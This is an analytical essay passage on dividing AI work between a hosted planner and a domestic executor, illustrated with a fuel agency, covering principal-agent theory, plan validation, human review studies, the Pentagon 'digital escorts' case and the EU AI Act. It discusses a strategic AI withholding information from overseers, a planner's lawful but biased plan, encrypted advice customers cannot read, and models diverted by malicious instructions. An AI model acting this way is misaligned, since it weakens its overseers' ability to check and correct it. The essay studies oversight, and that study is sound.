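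*u* ≈ *w*₁*U*₁ + *w*₂*U*₂ + … + *w*ₖ*U*ₖ + *c*,

where no weight is negative and *c* is a constant. In their example, several drug companies each sponsor a medical model that favours the sponsor's products. The doctor wants only the best treatment, and the companies' biases cancel out.

The fuel agency meets the condition with planners at 10 and −10 if every party's loss grows with the square of the distance from its ideal. The average of the two planners' losses is then

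½(*x* − 10)² + ½(*x* + 10)² = *x*² + 100,

which is the agency's own loss plus a constant. With planners at 10 and 6, every mix has its ideal somewhere between 6 and 10, so no mix matches the agency's aims.

When the condition holds, Collina and colleagues prove that a user who evaluates all the systems and then contracts with the best one does about as well as she would with a perfectly aligned system. They assume that she can work out how well each system would serve her, which a fuel agency could only estimate from trials. They also found that, across a wide range of opinion poll questions, a mix of language models came closer to people's answers than any single model did. This makes it more plausible that several imperfect planners are better than one, but a mix can still be some way from what the user wants. If all the available planners undervalue remote clinics, for example, adding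 more of them will not fix the problem.

The example has so far assumed that vendors care only about where the fuel goes. Most also want the contract, so they may compete even if their planners have the same bias. Romer and Rosenthal contrast their setter with two candidates for office, who both offer what the median voter wants because each wants to win. If both planners start at 4, one vendor can win the contract by having its model propose 3.9, the other can respond with 3.8, and so on until both propose 0.

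This requires the agency to notice the difference between 3.9 and 3.8. If it can compare only prices and speed, vendors will compete on those instead. The agency must also be able to switch vendors easily. If switching would be as bad for the agency as accepting a plan 2 away from its ideal, the current vendor can stay at 2 and keep the contract even when a rival offers 0. Romer and Rosenthal left open whether competition for the setter's role would remove all of the setter's power, and lock-in is one reason it might not.

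### When the executor cannot judge the plan

In most of these examples the agency could tell how good a plan was. In Aghion and Tirole's model it often cannot, which is why the planner's proposal decided 72 per cent of cases in the earlier example. The agency in the model may choose any plan, even one the planner never proposed, but it seldom knows which to choose.

A better planner also gives the agency less reason to learn. In the model, the benefit of becoming informed is proportional to

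1 − α*e*,

where α is again the agreement between the two sides' interests and *e* the planner's chance of finding a good plan. With α at 0.8, a planner that succeeds half the time leaves a benefit of 0.6. If it succeeds 90 per cent of the time, the benefit is 0.28. Checking is now worth less than half as much, so a sensible agency will do less of it. Real control can therefore shift to the planner whenever the provider releases a better model, even though the agency has kept all its rights.

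The veto still gives an uninformed agency some power. Aghion and Tirole point out that if some projects are worse than doing nothing, a superior can withhold approval until the subordinate proves that the proposal is not one of them. The proof must be what they call hard information, which the superior can verify at once. The fuel agency could demand proof that no hospital will fall below a day's supply. Proof that no other plan would have served the clinics better would be much harder to obtain.

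A subordinate may also prefer to keep the superior uninformed. In Aghion and Tirole's model, he volunteers information to help her investigate only if her favourite project would give him more than a share *e* of his best possible benefit, which means more than 90 per cent when *e* is 0.9. *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (2018) applied the model to AI and similarly suggested that a strategic system's incentive to inform its overseers may depend on what it believes they know. The paper called such implications speculative because nobody knew whether strongly strategic systems would develop. Vendors are more familiar strategic actors, and they may decide how much of a model's reasoning their customers can read.

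### The case for letting the planner decide

If the agency usually approves what it cannot assess, it could save time by giving up the decision. The best-known economic argument for doing so is in Dessein's *Authority and Communication in Organizations* (2002). *Leveraging private information when interests diverge* (Dominguez-Martinez and Sloof, 2026) explains that a manager who knows less than her adviser does better to delegate than to ask for advice if she knows his bias and the conflict between them is small compared with her own uncertainty. This is because a biased adviser who expects her to correct for his bias will distort his advice, and the distortion can harm her more than his bias would if he made the decision.

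For example, suppose a district needs between 0 and 100 truckloads of fuel, with every number equally likely. The planner's side knows the number and always wants to send ten more than the agency would. If the agency delegates the decision, it sends ten too many every time. If it keeps the decision and subtracts ten from each recommendation, a strategic planner's side will add ten to compensate, and precise numbers soon become meaningless. In the standard model of such advice, the planner's side can credibly convey only whether the need is below or above 30. The agency then sends 15 or 65 truckloads, the middle of each range. The planner's side has no reason to misreport, because at a need of exactly 30 it wants 40 truckloads, which is equally far from 15 and 65. The agency misses the true need by 14.5 truckloads on average, compared with ten under delegation.

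Dessein also finds that keeping a veto usually makes the manager worse off than delegating, unless the conflict of interest is extreme. *Delegation versus Veto in organizational games of strategic communication* disputes this, finding that a veto is better than delegation at any feasible level of conflict if it deters the adviser from proposing poor projects he would otherwise have carried out, and if such projects are common enough. In this model, a veto can be valuable even if the manager never uses it.

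The argument for delegation is weaker for a language model than for a human adviser, because it assumes that the adviser changes its advice in response to being second-guessed. If a model always recommends ten truckloads too many, whatever the agency does with the number, the agency can keep the decision and subtract ten. It then gets exactly what it wants, although it has to measure the bias again whenever the provider updates the model.

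Aghion and Tirole give a different reason to delegate, which is that a subordinate works harder when nobody can overrule him. In the earlier example, leaving aside the cost of effort, giving up the right to overrule lowers the agency's expected result from about 78 to 74 per cent of the best possible. To make up the difference, the planner would have to find a good plan 96 per cent of the time instead of 90. But there is little reason to expect that a language model would plan better if nobody could overrule it.

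Partial delegation is easier to justify. In Dominguez-Martinez and Sloof's laboratory experiment, managers chose among projects A, B and C, but only the worker knew which of four situations they were in. Both wanted the same project in three situations, but in the fourth the manager did best with A and the worker with C. If the chance that they want the same project is 60 per cent, a manager can expect 60 points from delegating fully, 64 from always choosing A, and 70 from letting the worker choose between A and B. The fuel agency could similarly let the planner dispatch routine deliveries without approval but bar it from drawing on the emergency reserve.

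The managers in the experiment often kept the decision and asked workers for advice instead of delegating. This worked better than the simplest theory predicts, because workers almost always told the truth when their interests matched the manager's and distorted it mainly when those interests conflicted. When managers did delegate, they imposed tighter limits as conflict became more likely. Because the workers were human, the results are better evidence of how officials might manage an AI planner than of how the planner would behave.

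### Aims that the executor cannot change

Most of these models give the adviser a fixed aim, and the argument for delegation also requires the manager to know what it is. Both assumptions are doubtful for a language model. *Human Misperception of Generative-AI Alignment* (2025) models the decision to delegate to generative AI without assuming that the system wants anything. Part of the user's expected loss comes from the system's bias relative to what would be best for an average person. Another part arises because the system does not fully adapt to this particular user, and equals

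(1 − ρ)²θ²,

where θ is the user's distance from the average and ρ is how far the system adapts. With ρ at 0.6, a user at distance 5 loses 4 and a user at distance 10 loses 16. A country with unusual roads or an unusual climate could therefore lose a lot from a planner that nobody designed to favour anyone else. The study also considers users who misjudge the system because they expect it to choose as people generally do, or as they themselves would.

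Aghion and Tirole mention recruitment, training and rules as possible ways for an employer to bring its interests and a subordinate's closer together. Park (2026), an economist at the Bank for International Settlements, argues in *Behavioural feasible set* that a customer of a commercial AI model has much less room to do this. Park calls the arrangement "stacked delegation", in which an organisation delegates judgement to a model whose limits an outside vendor has set. The customer can change its prompts and workflows, but these move the model's recommendations only within those limits.

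Park measures how far a model must move from its default before it reverses a recommendation. If it normally recommends one of two options with probability *p*, the required movement is at least

−½ ln(4*p*(1 − *p*)).

This value is 0.51 when *p* is 90 per cent, 1.61 when it is 99 per cent and 2.76 when it is 99.9 per cent. If the vendor's training allows less movement than this, no prompt will reverse the recommendation, however good the customer's reasons. In Park's tests, alignment training, which vendors use to instil values such as safety and honesty, made an open-weight model substantially harder to move.

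Park's argument does not cover organisations that host a model and control its alignment themselves. If a vendor hosts a fuel agency's planner, the argument implies that the vendor largely chooses α. The agency has more influence over *E*, the probability that its own staff can tell which plan is best.

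## What can an executor check in a plan before acting on it?

An agency that wants its own staff to know which plan is best can start by asking whether the rules permit each step of the plan it has, whether the steps together reach the goal, and whether another plan would be better. The gatekeepers and certificates described earlier mostly deal with permission. Del Rosario and colleagues want their verifier to check that a plan is logically sound and fits the organisation's objectives, as well as that it complies with security rules. A "refiner", sometimes the planner itself, then repairs whatever the verifier flags. No part of this arrangement is meant to look for a better plan.

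### Why checking is easier than planning

In classical planning, a branch of AI much older than language models, a situation is a list of facts that are true or false, such as "truck 7 is at the northern depot". An action has preconditions, which must hold before it can happen, and effects, which make some facts true and others false. Driving truck 7 from the northern depot to a hospital requires the truck to be at the depot, and afterwards the truck is at the hospital. A plan is a list of actions. It works if each action's preconditions hold when its turn comes and the goal holds at the end.

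A program called a plan validator can check every action's preconditions in a single pass through the plan. It starts from the current facts, tests the first action's preconditions, applies that action's effects and moves on to the next. A plan of 200 actions with five preconditions each needs about a thousand look-ups. Howey, Long and Fox published a well-known validator, VAL, in 2004. It also handles quantities and time.

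Finding a plan can be far harder than checking one. With *n* facts there are up to 2ⁿ situations, or about 1.1 trillion for 40 facts. Tom Bylander proved in 1994 that deciding whether any working plan exists is "PSPACE-complete", meaning it is at least as hard as every problem a computer can solve using memory that grows only moderately (polynomially) with the problem's size. No known method solves every case quickly, and most computer scientists believe that none exists. This result concerns the worst case, and many real planning problems are much easier. Some plans are also too long to read in practice, but a plan for a few hundred deliveries is short enough.

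Ruling out a better plan is hard for a related reason. A single better plan proves that the proposed one is not the best, and anyone can check it, but proving that no better plan exists requires an argument that covers every alternative, and nobody knows how to keep such arguments short in general. An executor that could never have written a plan may therefore be able to confirm that it works, but not whether a better one exists.

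### A lawful plan that favours one company

Suppose the fuel agency has to restock three depots with ten truckloads each. Two fuel companies, A and B, each have 20 truckloads available, and the law forbids either from supplying more than two thirds of the total. The table gives made-up prices in thousands of euros per truckload, including delivery.

| Depot | Company A | Company B | Planner's choice |
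|---|---|---|---|
| North | 22 | 20 | A |
| Centre | 21 | 20 | A |
| South | 20 | 24 | B |

Every purchase is lawful, since company A supplies exactly two thirds, and every depot receives its ten truckloads. A validator would pass the plan. It costs

(10 × 22) + (10 × 21) + (10 × 24) = 670,

or 670,000 euros. If the agency swaps the two companies at every depot, the result is just as lawful and costs 600,000. The planner's version sells twice as much of company A's fuel and costs the agency 70,000 euros more. This need not be deliberate.

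With one company for each depot, there are eight possible assignments here, and a clerk could try them all. With 40 depots there would be 1.1 trillion. Even then, the agency can calculate a lower bound on the cost of any plan by assuming that each depot's fuel is bought at the lowest price offered there. In this example the bound is 600,000 euros, so the planner's proposal is at most 70,000 euros too expensive. Finding this out takes one comparison per depot. If company B ran short, the best feasible plan might cost more than the bound, but the agency would still know the most it could be overpaying.

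Software for optimisation problems routinely reports bounds of this kind, so an agency could require one with every plan. The agency would then have some of the hard information that the superior in Aghion and Tirole's model can demand before approving a project. But a bound is only as accurate as the figures used to calculate it. The agency would still have to investigate any price list the planner supplied, and any claim that company A is "more reliable". A bound also can't show that a remote clinic is missing from the list of requests.

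### Steps that pass one at a time

An executor that approves steps separately can also miss their combined effect, because a limit on each step does not limit the total. Suppose the agency's rules allow any dispatch that takes no more than 10 per cent of a region's original stock. Ten dispatches of 8 per cent each would all be approved, though together they would take 80 per cent of the stock.

Harm can also come from a combination of different steps. He and Yu describe an AI agent that tries to repair a failing online service by proposing to change the network's security settings, add computers, replace the database passwords, return to an earlier version of the software and export diagnostic logs. Each proposal is a normal repair, but the network change may expose private services, the earlier version may bring back an old vulnerability, and the logs may contain personal data. An official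 who approves the export may not know that a colleague has already opened the network.

A validator works well in the fuel example if it receives the whole plan and the agency has written down the right condition, such as "at least 40 per cent of the stock remains in every region". It can then check, before the first truck leaves, whether the condition would still hold after the tenth. An agency that receives one request at a time can only keep a running total and stop at the limit. By then it may have sent the fuel to the wrong places. Neither method catches a harmful combination of steps that nobody thought to prohibit, so organisations also ask people to review plans.

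### How well people review plans

Gaole He, Demartini and Gadiraju (2025) tested such reviewers directly in *Plan-Then-Execute*. They analysed data from 248 people recruited online, who did six everyday tasks in a simulator, including exchanging currency, repaying a credit card and planning a trip. An agent built on GPT-3.5-turbo wrote a plan for each task and then carried it out. One group could only watch, another could edit the plan, a third could correct the agent's actions as it went along, and a fourth could do both. Three of the original plans were sound and three were faulty. Participants had to state whether they trusted each plan to produce a correct result.

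Depending on the task and the group, 75 to 97 per cent of people judged the sound plans correctly, and 3 to 27 per cent judged the faulty ones correctly. The overall average was about 50 per cent, which is what people would score if they trusted all six plans without reading them.

The currency task is the clearest failure. The user wanted to buy 10,000 euros and sell 5,000 dollars, but the plan put both transactions in one step. The simulator could carry out only one action per step, as the tutorial had explained, so one transaction never happened. None of the participants who could not edit the plan got a correct result, though 80 to 89 per cent of them trusted it. Only 10 to 13 per cent of those who could edit it got a correct result. A validator would have caught this fault, because one of the two transactions was missing at the end.

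The results for the other two faulty plans understate how well the reviewers did. The credit-card plan contained a mismatched action, yet the agent produced the right result 78 per cent of the time when nobody intervened. The experiment also used an old model and paid participants a bonus of only five pence for each good plan or correct result. All three faulty plans came from the tasks that people considered riskier, so the faulty and sound plans differed in perceived risk as well as quality.

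Letting people edit the plans also lowered the average scores of all three sound ones. In a task about setting alarms, the success rate fell from 95 per cent with no human involvement to 75 per cent when people could edit the plan but not the actions. Correcting actions during execution helped more consistently. In the trip task the plan was sound, but the agent often chose an itinerary that contradicted the request. Letting people intervene at that point raised the success rate from 3–6 per cent to 22–23 per cent. More than three quarters of these runs still failed, but people seem to find it easier to judge a concrete itinerary than an abstract plan. The fuel agency could apply this by showing its duty officer how many days' supply each hospital would have left, alongside the list of dispatches.

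Much of the research on automation bias, the tendency to rely too heavily on automated advice, has the same weakness as this experiment. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counted nine studies that found the bias and four that did not. Many of the nine used online workers who had no stake in the task and little knowledge of it. In all four studies without the bias, experts did tasks from their own field. The few studies that found the bias in experts doing realistic tasks found much less of it.

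A comparison of future army officers with civilians suggests the same. In *What is Human in Judgment?*, Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026) gave 236 cadets at the US Military Academy at West Point seven or ten seconds to decide from the shape of an aircraft's wings and tail whether it was friendly or hostile. The cadets then received a recommendation, right or wrong at random, from an "AI algorithm" or a "human analyst", and could change their answer. The comparison group was 702 people of similar age and education in nine countries.

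Members of the public changed their answers about equally often whether the adviser had undergone extensive testing (11.7 per cent) or was still in testing (11.4 per cent). Cadets changed theirs in 8.5 per cent of cases when the adviser had been extensively tested and 4.6 per cent when it was still in testing, so they took its testing into account. In the easier AI-advised rounds, where everyone could check the picture against a guide, the public switched to a wrong answer on the algorithm's advice in 9 per cent of trials. Kahn and colleagues conclude that cadets are less prone to automation bias and suggest that military education may be the reason.

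A simpler explanation is that the cadets were better at recognising aircraft. Before receiving any advice, they identified 77 per cent of the practice pictures correctly, while the public identified 52 per cent, barely better than guessing. The public survey also took place three years earlier, in 2022. On either explanation, an executor should choose reviewers who could do at least part of the planner's job.

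Even good reviewers may become less careful if the planner is usually right. Kahn and colleagues cite a 2016 review by Lyell and Coiera, which found that people made more errors of this kind when the automation was consistently accurate than when its accuracy varied. This fits Aghion and Tirole's model, in which a better planner gives the executor less reason to check.

### The digital escorts

For nearly a decade, engineers abroad, including in China, worked out what to do on the US Defense Department's cloud systems, and Americans with security clearances did it. The department depended on these Americans to review the engineers' plans, but they often could not do any of the planning themselves. Dudley and Burke (2025) revealed the arrangement in *A Little-Known Microsoft Program Could Expose the Defense Department to Chinese Hackers*, published by the investigative newsroom ProPublica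 on 15 July 2025. Both sides were human, but they divided the work in the same way as a split AI system.

The arrangement arose because only US citizens and permanent residents may handle the department's sensitive data. Much of Microsoft's technical workforce was in other countries, and the company told the government that hiring cleared American engineers just for this work would be very expensive. It used "digital escorts" instead. According to ProPublica's later podcast on the case, an engineer would send a block of code to an escort in an online chat, and the escort would paste it into the government's system. A contractor's advertisement for the escort job offered 18 to 28 dollars an hour, required mainly a security clearance, and listed most of the technical skills as "nice to have".

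The systems held the government's most sensitive unclassified data, including material that directly supports military operations. "We're trusting that what they're doing isn't malicious, but we really can't tell," one escort told ProPublica. Matthew Erickson, a former Microsoft engineer who had worked on the system, said that if a script called "fix_servers.sh" did something harmful, the escorts would have no idea.

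Erickson's example also shows why plan validators need an accurate description of each action's effects, which lets them check a plan with little computation. A script comes with only a name and its code, and computer scientists have proved that no general method can determine what every possible program will do. If the foreign engineers had been limited to a catalogue of operations with known effects, the escorts could have checked much more. The fuel agency has this advantage as long as its planner can request only "dispatch a truck" and similar operations, but not if the planner may also send code for the agency to run.

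Microsoft replied that its global workers had "no direct access to customer data or customer systems", that the escorts received training in protecting data and preventing harm, and that the programme met US government requirements. Pradeep Nair, a former vice president who said he had helped develop it, cited audit logs and other safeguards and called the remaining risk minimal. In a later statement to ProPublica, the company described the sessions as "tightly monitored". The department's IT agency said the foreign experts only "offer guidance and recommendations to authorized administrators who perform tasks". This describes formal control accurately but does not address whether the administrators understood the recommendations.

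Microsoft also said that it had disclosed the programme. ProPublica found that the security plan Microsoft submitted in 2025 did not mention foreign engineers or China, and former senior officials had never heard of digital escorts. No public evidence shows that an engineer misused the arrangement. The Pentagon opened an investigation into possible misuse but has told ProPublica that it cannot comment on whether it found any.

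The rules then changed quickly:

- **July 2025:** Three days after the article appeared, Microsoft announced that it had stopped using engineers in China to support the department's cloud systems.
- **August 2025:** Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced a formal letter of concern to Microsoft, an outside audit of the escort programme and the investigation, according to ProPublica.
- **September 2025:** New requirements limited the work to "personnel from non-adversarial countries". Escorts now have to be technically qualified in the system they give access to, and companies must log every command along with the identity of both people and their country of origin, ProPublica reported.
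- **December 2025:** A defence law barred people from China, Russia, Iran and North Korea from direct or indirect access to the department's cloud. It also required a briefing to Congress by June 2026 and annual briefings for three years after that.

Summaries of the law differ on whom it covers. Nextgov's *Defense authorization bill includes billions for cyber, intelligence matters* (2025) describes a ban on people physically located in certain countries, while GovWin IQ's *Cloud Computing Provisions in the FY 2026 NDAA* describes one on their citizens. A Chinese engineer working in Dublin would be banned only under the second description. According to GovWin IQ's *Cloud Computing Provisions in the Draft FY 2026 NDAA*, an earlier draft from the House of Representatives applied the ban even when a US citizen supervised the work, apparently because its drafters did not think supervision was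 enough.

In Aghion and Tirole's terms, the ban deals with α by excluding advisers whose governments' interests may conflict with the department's, and the requirement for qualified escorts deals with *E*. A fuel agency without a domestic planner of similar quality can't easily copy the ban, so qualified reviewers matter more to it. They will cost more than people hired mainly for their clearances, which reduces the saving from using a foreign planner. Logs are cheaper and help investigators afterwards, but they don't stop a harmful command from running.

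### What European law requires of overseers

The European Union has written some of these demands into law. Article 14 of its AI Act requires providers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, the overseers must be able to:

- understand what the system can and cannot do, and monitor it for problems
- remain aware of automation bias
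- interpret the output correctly
- decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output
- interrupt it with a stop button or a similar procedure.

When a system identifies people remotely from their faces or other physical features, at least two competent people must also separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, with some exceptions. Article 26 requires organisations that use high-risk systems to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. An escort hired mainly for their security clearance would be unlikely to qualify.

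These provisions make it easier for an executor to refuse a bad plan. But Article 14 does not require the provider to disclose which alternatives the system considered or left out, so an overseer could have every ability the article lists and still approve the plan that favours company A.

Article 14 may not cover the fuel agency. The Act's list of high-risk uses includes safety components in the supply of water, gas, heating and electricity, but it does not name diesel or petrol. The Act originally applied Article 14's duties to most high-risk systems from 2 August 2026. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying them to no later than December 2027 for the listed uses and August 2028 for AI built into regulated products, so an agency needs to check the amended dates.

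The Act does not apply to systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. An army's fuel planner would be exempt, but if the same system also allocated fuel to civilian hospitals, the exemption would not cover that use.

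## How much of the result does the planner decide?

The fuel agency could find out how much depends on its planner by replacing the planner and leaving everything else unchanged. Several research groups have run such experiments. Their acting system is a model with some tools, with no duty officers and no reason to refuse a plan, so the results concern competence and not the power to veto a plan.

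### Swapping the planner

*Multi-Agent Computer Use* (Koh, Salakhutdinov and Fried, 2026) tests AI agents on 36 desktop computer tasks. A manager model divides each task into parts, copies of a worker model carry them out, and the manager revises the plan as results come in. The worker is Qwen3.5-4B, a small open-weight model from the Chinese company Alibaba.

| Manager, with the same worker each time | Tasks completed (%) |
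|---|---|
| None | 25.0 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 33.3 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 36.1 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, Kimi K2.6 or Qwen3.6-27B | 41.7 |
| GPT-5.4 | 44.4 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 52.8 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 58.3 |

With Opus 4.6 as the manager, the success rate ranged from 44.4 per cent with a two-billion-parameter worker to 66.7 per cent with a 27-billion-parameter one. The choice of worker therefore mattered about as much as the choice of manager. But there were only 36 tasks, so each task is worth 2.8 percentage points and small differences mean little.

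The experiment by Koh and colleagues comes closer than the PlanTwin experiment to measuring dependence on a foreign provider. They ran Kimi K2.6 and Qwen3.6-27B on their own machines, and each completed 15 tasks as manager. GPT-5.4, which is available only as a hosted model, completed 16, and Opus 4.6 completed 21. A user who lost access to GPT-5.4 and switched to either of the self-run models would have completed one fewer task, and a user who lost Opus 4.6 would have completed six fewer. All these models now have successors, so the ranking is out of date, but the effect of losing a planner still depends on how good the best remaining one is.

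The gap can also shrink when the worker is stronger. On 200 long web-browsing tasks, Qwen3.6-27B completed 8.5 per cent alone, 32.0 per cent when it also served as the manager, and 34.0 per cent with Opus 4.6 as the manager. Nearly all the gain came from the arrangement, which includes working in parallel and retrying failed steps. On a different set of 609 web tasks, Qwen's management added only 3.0 points, while Opus's added 8.7.

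*Planning-Coding Separation in LLM-Based Code Generation* (Wang, Sun and colleagues, 2026) tested newer models on programming. One model wrote a short plan without code, and another wrote the program. On 175 problems, the small model Qwen3-4B solved 24.6 per cent alone and 50.1 per cent with plans from OpenAI's GPT-5.6-Sol. With plans from DeepSeek-V4-Pro, a Chinese open-weight model, it solved 42.7 per cent. An organisation with the hardware to run DeepSeek-V4-Pro could therefore have kept about 70 per cent of the improvement without a hosted planner. On a second set of 217 problems, it could have kept more than 80 per cent.

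A poor planner can be worse than none. Qwen3.8-27B solved 58.3 per cent of the first set alone, but only 50.9 per cent when it followed plans from its predecessor, Qwen3.5-27B. *Plan-and-Act* (2025) reports a larger drop on 165 web tasks. The researchers trained a version of Meta's Llama 3.3 to act on websites. It completed 37.0 per cent of the tasks with no planner, but only 23.6 per cent with an untrained one. The drop seems to have come from plans that did not fit the websites.

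Much of a good planner's value comes from revising the plan. When Koh and colleagues had Opus 4.6 write one plan that it could not change, the small worker's success rate rose from 25.0 to 27.8 per cent, a gain of one task. Larger planning budgets raised the rate to 47.2 and then 58.3 per cent. In *Plan-and-Act*, revision raised an untrained executor's success rate from 29.6 to 44.2 per cent. The fuel agency could therefore lose much of what a good planner adds if it settles the whole plan in advance.

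### Advice that arrives and is ignored

The cheaper model can also keep control of the task and get advice from a stronger one. In *Ask Your Advisor*, Sowietzki, Holter and colleagues (2026) tested this on 50 software repairs. Google's Gemini 3 Flash, set to low reasoning effort, completed 18 per cent alone, and Gemini 3.1 Pro completed 62 per cent. With advice from Pro at well-chosen moments, Flash completed 48 per cent.

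The timing of the advice mattered a great deal. Advice at random moments produced only 28 per cent, with a similar number of consultations. When the agent system's own coordinating model decided whether to consult, it requested advice less than once every two tasks and reached 29.3 per cent. The program that chose the good moments was a small table covering 24 situations, such as "late in the task, after an error, no advice yet". A domestic executor could easily run and inspect such a table itself.

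The main cause of 58 per cent of the remaining failures was that the cheaper model received relevant advice and did not act on it. This figure leaves out any cases in which the model ignored advice and succeeded, so it does not show that following advice is always better. Still, an executor that has the final decision can do worse as a result. *Do LLM Agents Execute the Plans They Declare?* (2026) found that executors designed for particular kinds of plan raised success from 48 to 92 per cent on simulated household tasks, but only from 36 to 44 per cent on software repairs.

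A planner also adds less when the executor is nearly as good. Anthropic's *The advisor strategy* (2026) reports that advice from Opus 4.6 raised the score of its small model Haiku 4.5 from 19.7 to 41.2 per cent on a test of difficult web searches. The same adviser improved the mid-sized Sonnet 4.6 by only 2.7 points on software repairs. More computing time can sometimes replace advice. In *Hindsight Structured Advice Distillation* (2026), a specially trained adviser raised a financial agent's score from 52.9 to 56.6 per cent. Without an adviser, the same agent reached 56.0 per cent on a high-effort setting, but cost $1.81 per question instead of $1.14.

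A customer using Anthropic's product may also be unable to find out why its agent acted. According to Anthropic's *Advisor tool*, the newest Opus model encrypts the advice it returns. The acting model, which also runs on Anthropic's servers, receives the advice in plain text, but the customer cannot read it. A customer who wants readable advice has to choose an older adviser. If the fuel agency used the encrypted version, it could check each request its agent made for a truck, but could not read the advice behind it.

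### Dividing the credit

A simple before-and-after comparison can give the planner too much or too little credit, because the value of a better planner depends on how good the executor already is. Suppose the fuel agency runs training exercises with a weak and a strong version of each half:

| | Weak executor | Strong executor |
|---|---|---|
| **Weak planner** | 30% success | 40% success |
| **Strong planner** | 60% success | 80% success |

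If the agency upgrades the planner first, the planner adds 30 points and the executor then adds 20. If it upgrades the executor first, the executor adds 10 and the planner then adds 40. The Shapley value is each component's average contribution over the possible orders, which is 35 of the 50 points for the planner and 15 for the executor.

In symbols, let *s*(*p*, *e*) be the success rate, where *p* and *e* are 0 for the weak version and 1 for the strong one. The planner's credit is

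½[*s*(1, 0) − *s*(0, 0)] + ½[*s*(1, 1) − *s*(0, 1)].

The executor's credit uses the same formula with the roles swapped, and the two credits always add up to the total gain. In the example, the upgrades add 30 and 10 points separately but 50 points together. The method splits the extra 10 points equally.

*Specialize Roles, Mix Deployments* (Jiang, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) used this method on five kinds of task. One row of the next table gives its result for questions about companies' financial documents, where the weak model was Qwen3.5 with 4 billion parameters and the strong model was Qwen3.5 with 27 billion. The other two rows apply the same formula to scores from the experiments above. In *Plan-and-Act*, "strong" means specially trained, with a planner that can revise its plan. In the programming test, the weaker model is DeepSeek-V4-Pro and the stronger one is GPT-5.6-Sol.

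| Task | Both weak | Strong planner only | Strong executor only | Both strong | Planner's credit | Executor's credit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Web tasks (*Plan-and-Act*) | 14.2 | 44.2 | 23.6 | 53.9 | 30.2 | 9.6 |
| Programming (Wang and colleagues) | 50.7 | 72.2 | 60.0 | 66.9 | 14.2 | 2.0 |
| Financial questions (Jiang and colleagues) | 28.7 | 20.0 | 60.0 | 57.3 | −5.7 | 34.3 |

Most of the credit went to the planner on the web and programming tasks. In the financial test, a better planner slightly lowered the score, because the hard part was the executor's job of finding evidence in long documents. On medical-records tasks, where success depended on choosing the right operation, Jiang and colleagues attributed 29.0 points to the planner and 3.0 to the executor. Fuel allocation is probably more like the medical test, since most of the difficulty is in deciding where the trucks should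 go.

The split also depends on what counts as planning. *Who's the MVP?* (Yang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) divides agents into four modules: planning, reasoning, action and reflection. The researchers started with a small Llama 3 model in every module, then tested all 16 combinations of modules that could keep it or switch to a stronger model. On a robot cooperation task, Claude 3.5 Sonnet raised the score by 83.8 points, of which planning accounted for 11.4, reasoning 38.8, action 31.9 and reflection 1.7.

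Planning seems unimportant here because the planning module only made the initial breakdown of the task, and the reasoning module worked out what to do next. The fuel agency's hosted model would do both jobs, which together contributed 50.2 points. In formal theorem proving, by contrast, the action module wrote the proof steps and accounted for 66.0 of 79.8 points. These models are long superseded, but the question of where to draw the boundary applies to any divided system.

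Jiang and colleagues also added a third model that checked the plan before the executor received it. Without the check, GPT-5.4 as planner and the Chinese model MiniMax-M2.7 as executor completed 80.4 per cent of a set of tool-use tasks. Success fell to 75.3 per cent when GLM-5.1, a weaker planner, checked GPT-5.4's plans, and rose to 83.8 per cent when GPT-5.4 checked GLM-5.1's. A checking model helped only if it was the better planner. The fuel agency might therefore do better to have its own model write the plan and the foreign one check it.

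### Why credit is not control over aims

All these experiments measure progress towards a goal the researchers chose. A planner that earns 35 of 50 points has made success more likely, but it may not have influenced what counted as success.

Suppose the fuel agency decides exactly how much each hospital and farm will receive and uses the planner only to choose delivery routes. Good routes could double the number of deliveries that arrive on time, and the planner would deserve most of the credit for that, but it would still have no influence over who gets the fuel.

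The choice of planner can also affect the result without changing the success rate. Suppose two planners both keep every hospital supplied for seven days, but one sends the remaining fuel to cities and the other sends it to remote districts. Replacing one with the other changes who gets that fuel, but the replacement earns no credit because the success rate stays the same.

A test of control would compare planners of similar ability but different aims, and measure how much of the difference between their plans remains after the executor's checks. In a made-up example, one planner proposes giving remote districts 10 per cent of the fuel and the other proposes 30 per cent. After the agency refuses some steps and corrects others, the districts receive 14 per cent under the first planner and 26 per cent under the second. The proposals differed by 20 points and the outcomes by 12, so 60 per cent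 of the difference remained. None of the experiments described here measured this, and none had a way to reward an executor for rejecting a plan that would have achieved the wrong goal.

### Does a model's origin tilt its proposals?

Researchers have studied whether a model's aims depend on the country where it was developed. Most tested models' answers to political questions, which are much easier to score than plans.

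The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the US standards institute NIST, evaluated several models from the Chinese company DeepSeek in 2025. Axios' *AI standards institute sounds alarm over DeepSeek* (2025) reports that the DeepSeek models gave four times as many inaccurate and misleading responses to politically sensitive questions as the American models did. CAISI also found that DeepSeek's most secure model was on average 12 times more likely than leading American models to follow malicious instructions that diverted it from the user's task. This second result matters for any agent, since it concerns actions as well as answers. However, it shows a weakness that anyone could exploit rather than a bias towards China.

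CAISI belongs to a government that is competing with China in AI. In NIST's announcement, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said the report "shows why relying on foreign AI is dangerous and shortsighted". A country that rents an American model could make the same argument about its supplier. The measurements may still be sound, but DeepSeek has since replaced the models CAISI tested. In April 2026 CAISI evaluated a successor, DeepSeek V4 Pro, and estimated that its capabilities were about eight months behind the frontier.

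The language of the question makes a large difference. CAISI found that Kimi K2 Thinking, another Chinese model with newer successors, agreed with about 26 per cent of the Chinese Communist Party's talking points when asked in Chinese and 7 per cent when asked in English. It showed very little censorship in Spanish and Arabic. *‘Multi-part case study on China’s media’* (Osmonbekov, 2026) reports that the American models GPT-4o and Claude Opus also gave researchers more Beijing-friendly answers in Chinese than in English. OpenAI and Anthropic had no obvious reason to want this, so a likelier cause is the Chinese-language text the models learned from.

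The evidence of intent is better for Chinese models. China's rules for public generative AI services, in force since August 2023, require those services to uphold "core socialist values", so developers have a legal reason to shape political answers. The rules are not evidence that anyone wants a Chinese model to misallocate another country's diesel.

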